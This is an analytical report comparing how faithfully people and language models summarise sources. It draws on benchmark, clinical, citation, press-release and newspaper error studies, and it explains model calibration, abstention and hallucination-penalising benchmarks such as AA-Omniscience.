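Liu and colleagues describe their human writers as a mixture of professional annotators, crowd workers and domain experts. The papers that introduced the datasets give a more complicated picture:

- **Novels.** Wei, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *CNNSum*, had several commercial models write a synopsis of each chapter. Human annotators then chose the key events, corrected conflicts and rewrote the result in their own words.
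- **News.** Huang, Laban and colleagues (2023), in *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights*, used GPT-3.5 to generate questions about each story and extract answers from the articles. People checked the results, but the references were lists of questions and answers, not prose. Liu and colleagues describe the dataset as containing "a single coherent summary" of each event, and don't explain the difference.
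- **Conference talks.** The references collected by Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *What Is That Talk About?*, are the abstracts of the papers that the speakers were presenting. The writers knew the whole paper, while the models had only the talk.
- **Research papers.** Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SciNews*, used news articles that researchers or their institutions had submitted to a science website, whose editors then revised them.
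- **EU laws.** These are the official summaries that accompany the legislation.

Only the EU summaries are clearly human summaries, in the usual sense, of the same documents the models were given. For novels, a model that had to summarise the whole book at once did worse than people who worked from models' chapter summaries. This is evidence for dividing up a long text and having a person check the result, but it is little evidence of how well people would do alone.

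The experts in this list, like the medical writers in Peters and Chin-Yee's study, also had advantages that most people lack. For example, a researcher writing an abstract is unlikely to misunderstand their own paper.

### Freshly written summaries

The references were public, so the models might have seen them in training. To rule this out, Liu and colleagues commissioned 120 new summaries, 24 for each dataset, from 81 crowd workers. The workers received the same sources and detailed prompts as the models, and had up to two hours for each summary. They could consult reference works but not AI tools.

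This is the fairest part of the study because it removes most of the problems with the original references. The table shows the human lead over the average of the five models. The first two columns of figures give raters' marks for faithfulness on the same 24 sources. The last column covers only the original references. It gives the difference, in percentage points, in the share of claims that an automatic checker could verify from the source alone.

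| Sources | Original references | Fresh summaries | Source-only check |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Novels | +0.34 | +0.38 | +6.3 |
| Research papers | +0.37 | +0.45 | −5.2 |
| News | +0.32 | +0.38 | +6.5 |
| Conference talks | +0.29 | +0.32 | +6.4 |
| EU laws | +0.38 | +0.44 | +6.3 |

The leads on faithfulness and informativeness were both slightly larger for the fresh summaries on every kind of source. Surprisingly, crowd workers did at least as well as researchers, editors and EU officials. They may have benefited from the prompts, which said what each summary should contain, whereas the original writers had different briefs. However, the lead on faithfulness grew by only 0.03 to 0.08 points, which could easily be due to chance with 24 sources in each group.

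The result for novels is hard to trust and deserves less weight than the results for news and EU laws. According to the models' prompt, a novel may be more than 100,000 characters long. At 300 characters a minute, reading that much would take about five and a half hours, but the workers had two hours. They may have received shorter extracts, skimmed, or broken the rule against using AI. The raters had the same problem, since they were supposed to check six summaries against the full text.

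### Did the rules favour people?

The raters used a broader definition of faithfulness than this report does. Under their guidelines, they judged whether every claim was factually accurate, and could look up widely accepted general knowledge that wasn't in the source. The writers of the original references were free to add helpful background and lost no marks for it if it was true. But four of the five prompts told the models to add nothing, so a model that followed that instruction could not benefit from the rule.

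The source-only check removes this advantage, and people still summarised more faithfully than models on every kind of source except research papers. Across the other four kinds of source, about 17% of the claims in human summaries failed the check, compared with 24% in the models' summaries. Outside knowledge therefore doesn't seem to explain most of the human lead.

Even so, 17% is a surprisingly high failure rate for careful writers, and much of it probably comes from mistakes by the checker, which ran on GPT-5.4. For the conference talks, the checker compared each summary with a transcript, although the prompt had told the models to use the slides as well, so it could count a correct figure from a slide as unsupported. The human lead was also almost identical on four very different kinds of source, which is odd.

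The fresh summaries have not been checked against their sources alone, with no credit for outside knowledge. Such a check would compare people and models given the same source and instructions. The existing results suggest that people summarise more faithfully, but each leaves open another explanation that the other rules out.

The study also dates from spring 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with them. These models may have closed a gap of a few tenths of a point, but newer models have not always been more faithful than the ones they replaced.

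### Hospital summaries

When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a discharge summary for whoever will look after the patient next. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared the narrative sections of 100 discharge summaries from the University of California, San Francisco, with versions by GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023. The patients had stayed for three to six days. Two hospital doctors checked both versions against the full clinical notes without knowing which was which, and a third person merged their lists of errors.

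| Average per summary | GPT-4 Turbo | Doctors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Hallucinations | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| All errors | 2.91 | 1.82 |

The model made 60% more errors than the doctors, and omissions account for about four-fifths of the difference. Inaccuracies and hallucinations together averaged 1.16 per summary for the model and 0.96 for the doctors. The model invented facts no more often than the doctors did. Some of the doctors' apparent hallucinations may have been true, because a doctor could have learnt something at the bedside that wasn't in the notes.

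The reviewers also rated each error's potential for harm from 0 to 7. The average was almost the same for the model's errors (1.35) and the doctors' (1.34). Six of the model's errors and five of the doctors' scored 4 or more, meaning they could cause permanent harm. All but one of these 11 were omissions. Because the model made more errors, its summaries seemed riskier overall, scoring 0.84 compared with 0.36 for the doctors'. Both scores are below 1, which represents mild and temporary distress or inconvenience.

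*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, a larger study from April 2025, tested a tool built into the record system of a Dutch academic hospital. Eight clinicians rated 292 pairs of summaries without knowing whether a doctor or the tool had written each one. They found the tool's summaries less complete but more concise, with no significant difference in correctness. However, both reviewers fully trusted 95.5% of the doctors' summaries and only 85.3% of the tool's. They rejected nine of the tool's summaries (3.1%).

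Doctors had a clearer lead in emergency medicine, where they write handoff notes for the team taking over a patient's care. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, 91% of ratings gave the doctors' notes full marks for correctness, compared with 65% for the model's. The doctors' notes also scored higher for patient safety (4.50 against 4.06 out of 5) and even for readability, usually a strength of models.

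Models seem to do better when the reader is the patient. *Large Language Models Improve Readability and Quality of Patient-Facing After-Visit Summaries*, a blinded comparison of summaries for 50 patients in San Diego, reported that the model's versions were better written and no more likely to cause harm. Doctors usually write these summaries in a hurry and are used to writing for colleagues, so they may be easier to beat at this task.

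In both studies of discharge summaries, the model's main weakness was omission. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that people scored higher than models on informativeness as well as faithfulness. The San Francisco researchers suggest that a prompt asking for completeness might reduce omissions but make the summaries longer. GPT-4 Turbo is now very old, and current models may well omit less, but the clinical studies didn't test them.

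### What would make a comparison fair?

In a fair comparison, the people and the model have the same source, the same instructions and a similar amount of space, and the graders don't know who wrote each summary. All four comparisons in the table hid the writers' identities from the graders, but none met all three of the other conditions.

| Comparison | Same source? | Same instructions? | Matched length? | Time for each human summary |
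|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, freelancers | Yes | Similar | Yes | 12–15 minutes |
| Liu and colleagues, original references | Not always | No | No | Not controlled |
| Liu and colleagues, fresh summaries | Yes, plus reference works | Yes | No | Up to 2 hours |
| San Francisco discharge summaries | No | No | No | Ordinary working conditions |

A comparison can favour either side when the person and the model have different sources. Doctors who have treated a patient are less likely to misunderstand the notes, but a reviewer who has only the notes may mark their extra knowledge as a hallucination. A test of summarising alone should use a writer who has never met the patient. A hospital choosing between its doctors and a model should compare the model with the treating doctor, and ideally let reviewers ask that doctor where an unexplained fact came from.

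Instructions matter because people summarise for different purposes. *Can Large Language Model Summarizers Adapt to Diverse Scientific Communication Goals?* (2024) used research papers that each had more than one human summary. The researchers treated one human summary as the correct answer and scored another, like the models' summaries, on how closely it matched. Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 did better than the second person, both on this test and when people judged a sample of 30. The researchers declined to conclude that the models were better summarisers. Two people may both summarise a paper well but emphasise different parts, and one will then score badly if the other's summary is the standard.

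How long people should get to summarise each document depends on the purpose of the comparison. Writing a discharge summary takes 15 to 30 minutes, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries*. The notes in the San Francisco study ran to as many as 31,000 tokens, or perhaps 23,000 words, which would take well over an hour just to read, so doctors have to skim and rely on memory. Allowing two hours per document gives a better idea of what people can do, but 20 minutes is closer to the work a model would replace.

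Longer summaries tend to be more complete but to contain more errors. Liu and colleagues found that the human summaries were shorter than the models', which makes the human lead on informativeness more impressive but the human lead on faithfulness less impressive. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing summaries of similar length. They asked the model for 25 words because its summaries always ran over the requested length, and the averages were 52 words for the model and 53 for the freelancers.

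Even when graders aren't told who wrote a summary, its style can reveal the writer. The San Francisco doctors may have been recognisable because they used more abbreviations than the model. Graders also have different tastes. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance, agreement on which summary was better was only 0.07 among Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues' readers and 0.044 among the experts in *On Learning to Summarize with Large Language Models as References* (2023). Liu and colleagues achieved at least 0.70 on every quality, partly by selecting raters who agreed with their experts and excluding those whose scores drifted from the rest. This makes the scores more consistent, but it also means they reflect the standards of five experts.

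A count of specific errors depends less on taste than an overall preference does, and can give a different answer. The San Francisco reviewers liked the model's and the doctors' discharge summaries about equally, and their ratings for overall quality did not differ significantly (3.67 for the model and 3.77 for the doctors), but the model's summaries contained more errors.

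## How often do professionals misreport their sources?

In medical papers, researchers misreport the source in about one in six citations and seriously misreport it in about one in twelve. Exaggeration is more common in university press releases, and people who appear in newspaper stories find factual errors in about half of those stories. These figures come mostly from ordinary work, where people face deadlines and rarely expect anyone to check. That makes them a better guide to everyday accuracy than a study that gives writers up to two hours for each summary, but few of the figures are directly comparable with a model's hallucination rate.

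### Citations in medical papers

Researchers who study these errors call any claim with a reference attached a "quotation", even if it is a paraphrase. They check one as follows:

1. They select references, usually at random, from published articles.
2. They find each cited paper and compare it with the claim.
3. They grade the claim as correct, a minor error or a major error. In the better studies, two people do this independently.

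In a major error, the cited paper contradicts the claim, fails to support it or has nothing to do with it. For example, some authors wrote that immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, but cited sources that never mentioned the syndrome. A minor error would be writing "42 patients" when the original paper reported 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Misspelt names and wrong page numbers don't count as either.

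Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, pooled 28 of these studies, covering 7,321 references. They estimated that 25.4% of references involved an error and 11.9% a major one. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 studies covering 32,074 quotations. Their estimates were lower, at 16.9% for all errors (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%) and 8.0% for major ones.

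The lower rate reflects a change in counting and isn't evidence that researchers became more careful. The first analysis mostly divided errors by the number of references, and the second divided them by the number of quotations, which is larger because authors cite each reference 1.56 times on average. Recounting the original 28 studies by quotation gives 17.0%, and the rate has shown no trend since the 1980s. Both methods also give about the same number of serious errors in a typical paper. A paper with 50 references would have about six, whether calculated as 11.9% of 50 references or 8.0% of 78 quotations.

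The true rate may be higher than 16.9%. Almost half the studies reported only the number of references, so Baethge and Jergas had to estimate the number of quotations. Those studies averaged 12.7%, compared with 21.5% for the rest. Some studies counted at most one error per reference, and dividing that count by a larger number of quotations would make the rate too low. But the total also includes cases where an author cited a review instead of the original research, which is poor practice but may not mislead anyone about the finding. The figure for major errors avoids that problem, and assessors seem to agree on major errors more often than on minor ones.

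### Press releases

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 press releases issued in 2011 by 20 leading British universities with the research papers they announced and with 668 resulting news stories. They looked for three kinds of exaggeration, and for each kind counted only the releases where it could occur.

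| Kind of exaggeration | Relevant releases | Exaggerated releases | Exaggerated news after an exaggerated release | Exaggerated news after other releases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| More direct advice than in the paper | 213 | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A stronger causal claim than in the paper, based on a correlation | 182 | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Research on animals or cells applied to people | 105 | 36% | 86% | 10% |

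Some of these changes were probably small. The researchers rated causal claims on a seven-point scale with separate levels for "might increase" and "can increase". They also judged each release against its paper, so a release that repeated an exaggeration in the paper would not count as exaggerated.

Journalists probably pick up exaggerations mainly by copying press releases, but some may have heard the same claims directly from the scientists. Exaggeration didn't clearly attract more coverage. Of the releases with overstated causal claims, 57% led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rates of exaggeration may be out of date, since Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, reported an improvement.

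### Newspaper stories

Since the 1930s, researchers have measured newspaper accuracy by sending stories to the people quoted or described in them and asking what is wrong. The largest of these studies, published by Scott Maier in 2005, covered 4,800 stories from 14 American newspapers and drew replies from 3,287 people. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) reports that they found a factual error, such as a misquotation or a wrong number, in 48% of the stories. They found something they considered misleading in 46.5%, most often because essential information was missing. Jonathan Stray, who reproduces Maier's results on his website, reports that 61% of stories had an error of either kind, with an average of 1.36 errors per story. Earlier American studies had found errors in 41% to 60% of stories.

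People who appear in a story are not neutral judges of it, and reporters often disagree with them about what counts as an error. Most of the errors were fairly minor, with an average severity of 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 7. But bias among those who replied can't explain the whole result, because about a third of the stories would have contained a factual error even if everyone who didn't reply had found nothing wrong. Porlezza and colleagues also describe an Irish study in which researchers checked 54 newspaper items themselves and found errors in 29.

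Few readers learn of these mistakes. According to Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk*, Maier followed up 1,220 stories with factual errors and found that the newspapers had corrected 23. Only about one in ten of the people who noticed an error had told the newspaper.

### Medical notes

Patients can spot mistakes in a doctor's notes because they were at the appointment. Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020) surveyed patients of three American health systems for *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care Notes*. Of the 22,889 who had read at least one note in the past year, 21.1% had found a mistake, and 42.3% of those described the worst one as somewhat or very serious. In one patient's notes, "DCIS", a very early form of breast cancer, was recorded as "disseminated cancer", and another doctor offered the patient condolences.

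The 21.1% is a share of patients, not of notes. Among patients who had read only one note, 9.9% had found a mistake, compared with 27% of those who had read four or more. The 9.9% is closer to a rate per note. Only 21.7% of invited patients replied, nobody checked the mistakes they reported, and they will have missed some errors, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

In *Lost in transcription*, Treloar, Ting and colleagues (2025) filmed 135 surgical ward rounds at two Australian hospitals and compared what people said with the notes written by interns, the most junior doctors. Of 1,230 points that could seriously affect a patient's progress, the interns recorded 67.6% correctly and 4.1% incorrectly, and left out 28.3%. In one case, the team decided to remove a urinary drain, but the intern wrote that it should stay in. Accuracy ranged from 35.5% for the worst intern to 88.9% for the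 best. Everyone knew they were being filmed, so ordinary notes may be less accurate.

Treloar and colleagues started with what people had said, so they couldn't count things that an intern had made up. Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019) looked for invented entries in *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior*. They observed nine emergency doctors with 180 patients and told the doctors that the study was about how they worked. The doctors' notes recorded 1,429 physical examinations of individual body parts that observers could have verified, but the observers confirmed only 53.2% of them. They confirmed only 38.5% of the entries about symptoms the doctors had supposedly discussed, partly because a blanket statement that everything else was normal counted as 14 entries.

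Many of these entries probably came from templates that automatically fill in normal findings, and American payment rules gave doctors a reason to document more. The unconfirmed examinations were mostly those less relevant to the patient's complaint. Among patients with abdominal or urinary complaints, observers could not confirm 27 of 33 recorded examinations of the ears, nose or throat, compared with 3 of 55 examinations of the abdomen or genitals.

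### Which comparisons with models are fair?

If each quotation in a medical paper had an 8.0% chance of being seriously wrong, and errors were independent, a paper with 78 quotations would have a 99.8% chance of containing at least one serious error. GPT-6 Astra reportedly makes an unsupported claim in 8.7% of its summaries. The share of papers with an error can't be compared directly with the share of summaries with one, because a paper makes far more claims than a summary does.

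Converting everything to a rate per claim helps, but it can make people look unfairly bad. If a summary has ten claims and an 8.7% chance of containing an error, the error rate per claim is about 1%, far below the researchers' 16.9%. But the model is given the article and told to use nothing else, while a researcher may be citing a paper they read years ago or know only from its abstract. The citation studies measure how carefully people work rather than how well they could summarise a document if asked to.

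The table pairs the human results with the most similar model results. The figures in each row count roughly the same thing, but none of the rows is a controlled comparison.

| Unit | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Citation in biomedical research | 8.0% seriously wrong | 10.6% or 15.9% to a paper that doesn't support the claim, depending on the judge model |
| Account of a research paper | 33% to 40% of press releases exaggerated, depending on the kind of exaggeration | Restricted conclusions broadened in 18% of cases (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) or 60% (ChatGPT-4o) |
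| Important fact in the source | 28.3% missing from ward-round notes | About a third to a half missing from summaries by leading models of 2023 to 2025 |
| News story or answer about the news | 48% with a factual error | 20% with a significant accuracy problem |

The comparison of citations is the most useful, because both the models and the researchers had to find a paper and report it. The model figures come from *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test in which three Chinese models answered unsolved biomedical questions. Judge models checked 4,649 of their citations, leaving out any to papers that didn't exist. The most accurate of the three, DeepSeek-V4, cited a paper that didn't support its claim 7.6% or 13.1% of the time, so it may be about as reliable as a researcher on this measure.

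The judge model behind the 15.9% figure also rated 46.7% of the three models' citations as only partly supporting the claim. If all of these were minor errors, the models' total error rate would be 62.6%, compared with 16.9% for researchers. But the people who check human citations seem to be more lenient than the judge model. For example, Jergas and Baethge accepted a claim that psychiatrists had long debated a subject when the papers cited were examples of that debate. A strict detector might reject many citations like this. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found that around half of the cited medical statements in Google's AI Overviews lacked adequate support, but it also used an automatic detector that was stricter than human coders.

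The other rows support only loose conclusions. Press officers and some models tend to exaggerate research, but the studies defined exaggeration too differently to show which is worse. Interns and models both leave out a large share of important facts, but the interns had to listen while writing, and the models had to keep their summaries short. The news figures are the least comparable, since the 48% includes trivial errors such as misspellings and the 20% includes only errors that journalists considered significant.

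### Do people and models make different kinds of error?

Many human errors come from copying. An author who takes a finding from a review instead of the original paper will repeat any mistake in the review, and Baethge and Jergas estimated that 5.3% of quotations rely on a secondary source. Porlezza and colleagues cite German research in which newspapers repeated news agencies' mistakes. Other errors come from misunderstanding or haste. The people in Maier's study blamed a reporter's poor grasp of the subject for about a quarter of the flawed stories, and deadline pressure for about a fifth. Self-interest also causes errors, because universities want publicity and doctors want to be paid.

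Models have no career to advance. Their typical error is to add a plausible detail that isn't in the source, though they don't always invent it. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined numbers in papers written by AI research agents. Of 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were real results from the wrong experiment, measurement or run, and only 6 were missing from the agents' files. People also add plausible things that never happened, as in the emergency doctors' notes.

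Some errors by AI systems are unlike anything a person would write. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, Dutch-speaking cardiologists describe software that listens to appointments and drafts the notes, and that once turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", Dutch for "plant care". A doctor would notice that at once, but a wrong but believable dose could easily go unnoticed. These tools may capture more of a conversation than people do. In a small trial, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, the software's notes scored higher than clinicians' for thoroughness (4.56 against 3.94 out of 5) and slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83).

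A more important difference is that the same model can make the same mistake for thousands of users. *sciwrite-lint* (2026), a paper on software for checking manuscripts, reports that one fabricated reference appeared in 16 independent papers. Different models also tend to make similar mistakes. On questions about Colombian law, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more errors in common, so the problem may not disappear as models improve.

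None of these studies tested summaries, where errors may be less alike because each error depends on the wording of a particular document. Human errors can also spread widely, as the press releases show, but a journalist who finds the same claim in ten newspapers may be able to trace it to one release. Someone who gets the same answer from several models has no similar way to trace it, and may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. In the Colombian test, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

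## How well do models know what they do not know?

Different models tend to make the same mistakes, so asking a second model is a weak check on the first. It takes less work to use the model's own confidence and check only the answers where that confidence is low. Current models have some ability to tell when they are likely to be wrong, but much of it seems to be recognising questions that are hard for any model. They also often answer when it would be better to decline. Most of the evidence comes from short factual questions, which are much easier to mark than summaries.

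### Calibration, sensitivity and abstention

Researchers can measure a model's confidence by asking it for a percentage, asking whether it knows the answer, or reading the probability it assigns to its answer. Confidence is well calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. It is sensitive if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A model should abstain, or decline to answer, when its confidence is too low for the task.

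Imagine a model that answers ten questions and gives its confidence in each answer:

| Answers | Confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 5 | 90% | 3 | 60% | 30 points too confident |
| 5 | 30% | 2 | 40% | 10 points too cautious |

Its average confidence is 60% and its accuracy is 50%, so

overconfidence = average confidence − accuracy = 10 percentage points.

This makes the model look better than it is, because its excess caution on one group partly cancels its excess confidence on the other. Expected calibration error (ECE) counts the size of each gap and ignores its direction. With the answers sorted by confidence into B groups of equal size,

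ECE = (1/B) × Σ |accuracy of group − average confidence of group|,

which here is (30 + 10)/2, or 20 points.

A common measure of sensitivity is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The example has 25 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 9 pairs and equal confidence in 12, so the AUROC is (9 + 6)/25, or 0.60.

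A model can be well calibrated but bad at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, or the reverse. If it is right half the time and always gives 50% confidence, its calibration is perfect, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) describes the opposite case, in which someone gives 100% confidence to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one. Poor calibration is easier to fix, because anyone with a record of past answers could learn that "99%" means "wrong". If the confidence scores don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, adjusting them can't add that information.

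Sensitivity is hard to compare between models, because a model that is better at a task is usually also better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Psychologists account for this with a measure called meta-d′, designed for tasks with two possible answers. Ordinary d′ measures how well someone tells the two apart. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the same confidence ratings. If meta-d′ divided by d′ is 1, the ratings used all the available information, and a lower ratio means they used only some of it. Servajean and Servajean tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three simple tasks, such as judging whether someone had deleted a "the" from a sentence. Every ratio was between 0.5 and 1.

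### Early optimism

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities the largest models assigned to answers closely matched how often those answers were correct, and calibration generally improved with model size. Calibration became much worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options, because the models tended not to choose it.

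For open questions, the researchers used two measures:

- **P(True)** is the probability a model gives to its own answer being true. Answers that the largest model rated above 50% were much more likely to be right than its answers in general. It judged short answers better if it first saw several of its other attempts at the question.
- **P(IK)**, short for "I know", is the model's estimate, before it answers, of its chance of being right. The researchers had each model answer trivia questions 30 times each, then trained it to predict how often it would be right.

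After this training, the largest model's P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions. This performance carried over unevenly to other tasks, with an AUROC of 0.93 for arithmetic but only 0.62 for mathematical word problems and 0.61 for completing passages from stories. Adding story passages and other tasks to the training raised the story figure to 0.85.

P(IK) also changed when the prompt included source documents, although the training hadn't included any. The largest model's P(IK) was 18% when it was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. It rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

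Most of these results come from models that had only learnt to predict text. Chatbots go through further training, often based on human ratings of their answers, which can damage calibration. Kadavath and colleagues found that such models seemed badly calibrated, though adjusting the temperature setting once largely corrected the problem on three tests. OpenAI found that GPT-4's calibration also declined after such training.

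### Why models guess

In May 2025, researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a computer scientist, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains such answers in two stages.

The explanation starts with a model that has only learnt to predict text. Such a model learns that a date follows "was born on", but no pattern in the language reveals the date for a person whose birthday was missing from its training data. The paper proves that

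error rate ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here m is the fraction of statements misclassified when the model's probabilities are used to sort an equal mix of valid statements and errors. |V|/|E| is the number of possible valid statements divided by the number of possible errors, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from being calibrated. A birthday has 364 wrong dates for each right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny, and training a model to predict text pushes δ towards zero. If the model's probabilities don't separate right dates from wrong ones at all, m is close to a half and the error rate must be close to 100%. A model could avoid errors by always replying "I don't know", but it would be a poor imitation of its training text and δ would be large.

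For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, a model's minimum error rate is roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. Because this result is about facts recalled from memory, it is most relevant to summarising when a model adds background that isn't in the source.

These errors aren't inevitable in a finished product. A system that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never invent a birthday. Kalai and colleagues argue that the errors persist after further training because of how developers test their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave little.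 Developers who choose between models by their scores will therefore tend to choose the ones that guess.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, the set of hard factual questions that Oumi used to test Google's AI Overviews. o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

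The usual remedy is to subtract marks for wrong answers. If a model's chance of being right is p and a wrong answer costs L points, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p)L,

compared with 0 for abstaining. Now set L to t/(1 − t), where t is the lowest confidence at which we want the model to answer. Answering is worthwhile if

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0, which simplifies to p > t. The model should therefore answer only when its chance of being right is above t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%.

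Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, so that a model can guess when the penalty for errors is low and abstain when it is high. They tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. With scoring equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question.

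They also tried to reduce errors by having the model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. With no scoring rule in the prompt, this lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, but the published scores imply that its wrong answers fell from 44% of questions to 14%. Most users would probably prefer the more cautious version, but a leaderboard based on accuracy would rank it lower.

This shows that accuracy scores can discourage a useful safeguard, but it does not show how much of the guessing in current models is due to them. Better benchmarks might help less than the experiment suggests. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model could learn to abstain when a prompt specifies the penalty and still guess in ordinary use.

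### A benchmark that penalises wrong answers

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test called AA-Omniscience that subtracts a point for each wrong answer. The original version, described by Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) in *AA-Omniscience*, had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The models have no documents or search tools and are prompted to answer only if they are confident. A grading model marks each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question about the heating value of a type of coal coke, for example, 24.8 is correct and 25 is partly correct.

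The test has two main measures of reliability:

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted).

This hallucination rate measures how often a model gave a wrong answer when it failed to give a right one. Unlike the rate for summaries, it leaves correct answers out of the count.

When the benchmark launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it got about half of all the questions wrong. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), released in October, removed questions that had become too easy. Even so, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54, compared with 4.8 for the best model a year earlier.

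Two other models show why the hallucination rate is easy to misread. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a reported hallucination rate of about 70%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but reportedly answered only about 48% of questions correctly. Their results for every 100 questions were roughly as follows.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Argon |
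|---|---:|---:|
| Correct | 68 | 48 |
| Incorrect | 22 | 2 |
| Partly correct or not attempted | 10 | 50 |
| Net score | 46 | 46 |
| Hallucination rate | 22/32, about 70% | 2/52, about 4% |
| Wrong when it answers | 22/90, about 24% | 2/50, about 4% |

The last row leaves out partly correct answers. Claude Fable 5.1 is wrong in about a quarter of the answers it gives, which is a serious problem but far below the 70% that readers might infer from the term "hallucination rate".

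The equal net scores depend on the choice of a one-point penalty. With no penalty, Fable would lead by 68 to 48. With a penalty of 3 points, Argon would lead by 42 to 2. Someone who plans to look up every answer anyway might prefer Fable, because it offers more right answers, while someone who will act on the answers without checking should prefer Argon. (Fable might also abstain more if the prompt stated a larger penalty.)

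Argon seems to choose well when to abstain. About 96% of the answers it gave were correct. If it had declined questions at random, it would have got about 96% of those right too, which is unlikely because no model on the benchmark had an accuracy above 68%. We can infer less about Fable's self-knowledge from its results. It may be unable to tell which of its answers are wrong, or it may have low confidence in many of them and answer anyway.

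The hallucination rate can also make a model that knows more look worse. A model that gets 80 questions right and 10 wrong and declines 10 has a rate of 50%. One that gets 40 right and 10 wrong and declines 50 has a rate of 17%, although both gave 10 wrong answers. The rate is therefore of little use without the accuracy figure.

### Do models know their own limits?

A model could abstain sensibly just by recognising which questions are hard, without knowing anything about itself. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) tested whether a model's confidence reflects its own particular abilities. They asked 20 models, ranging from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to judge yes or no whether they could answer each question in six benchmarks covering general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming.

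If a Claude model is more confident than a Gemini model that it can answer a question, the Claude model should do better on that question. Moran and Whiting checked this for every pair of models, using a correlation that is 0 if differences in confidence are unrelated to differences in performance. The average correlation was 0.037 for general knowledge, and 0.025 and 0.072 for two sets of mathematics problems. Among models of similar overall accuracy, even this weak relationship disappeared on every benchmark except the second set of mathematics problems. A model's confidence therefore predicted another model's performance about as well as it predicted its own.

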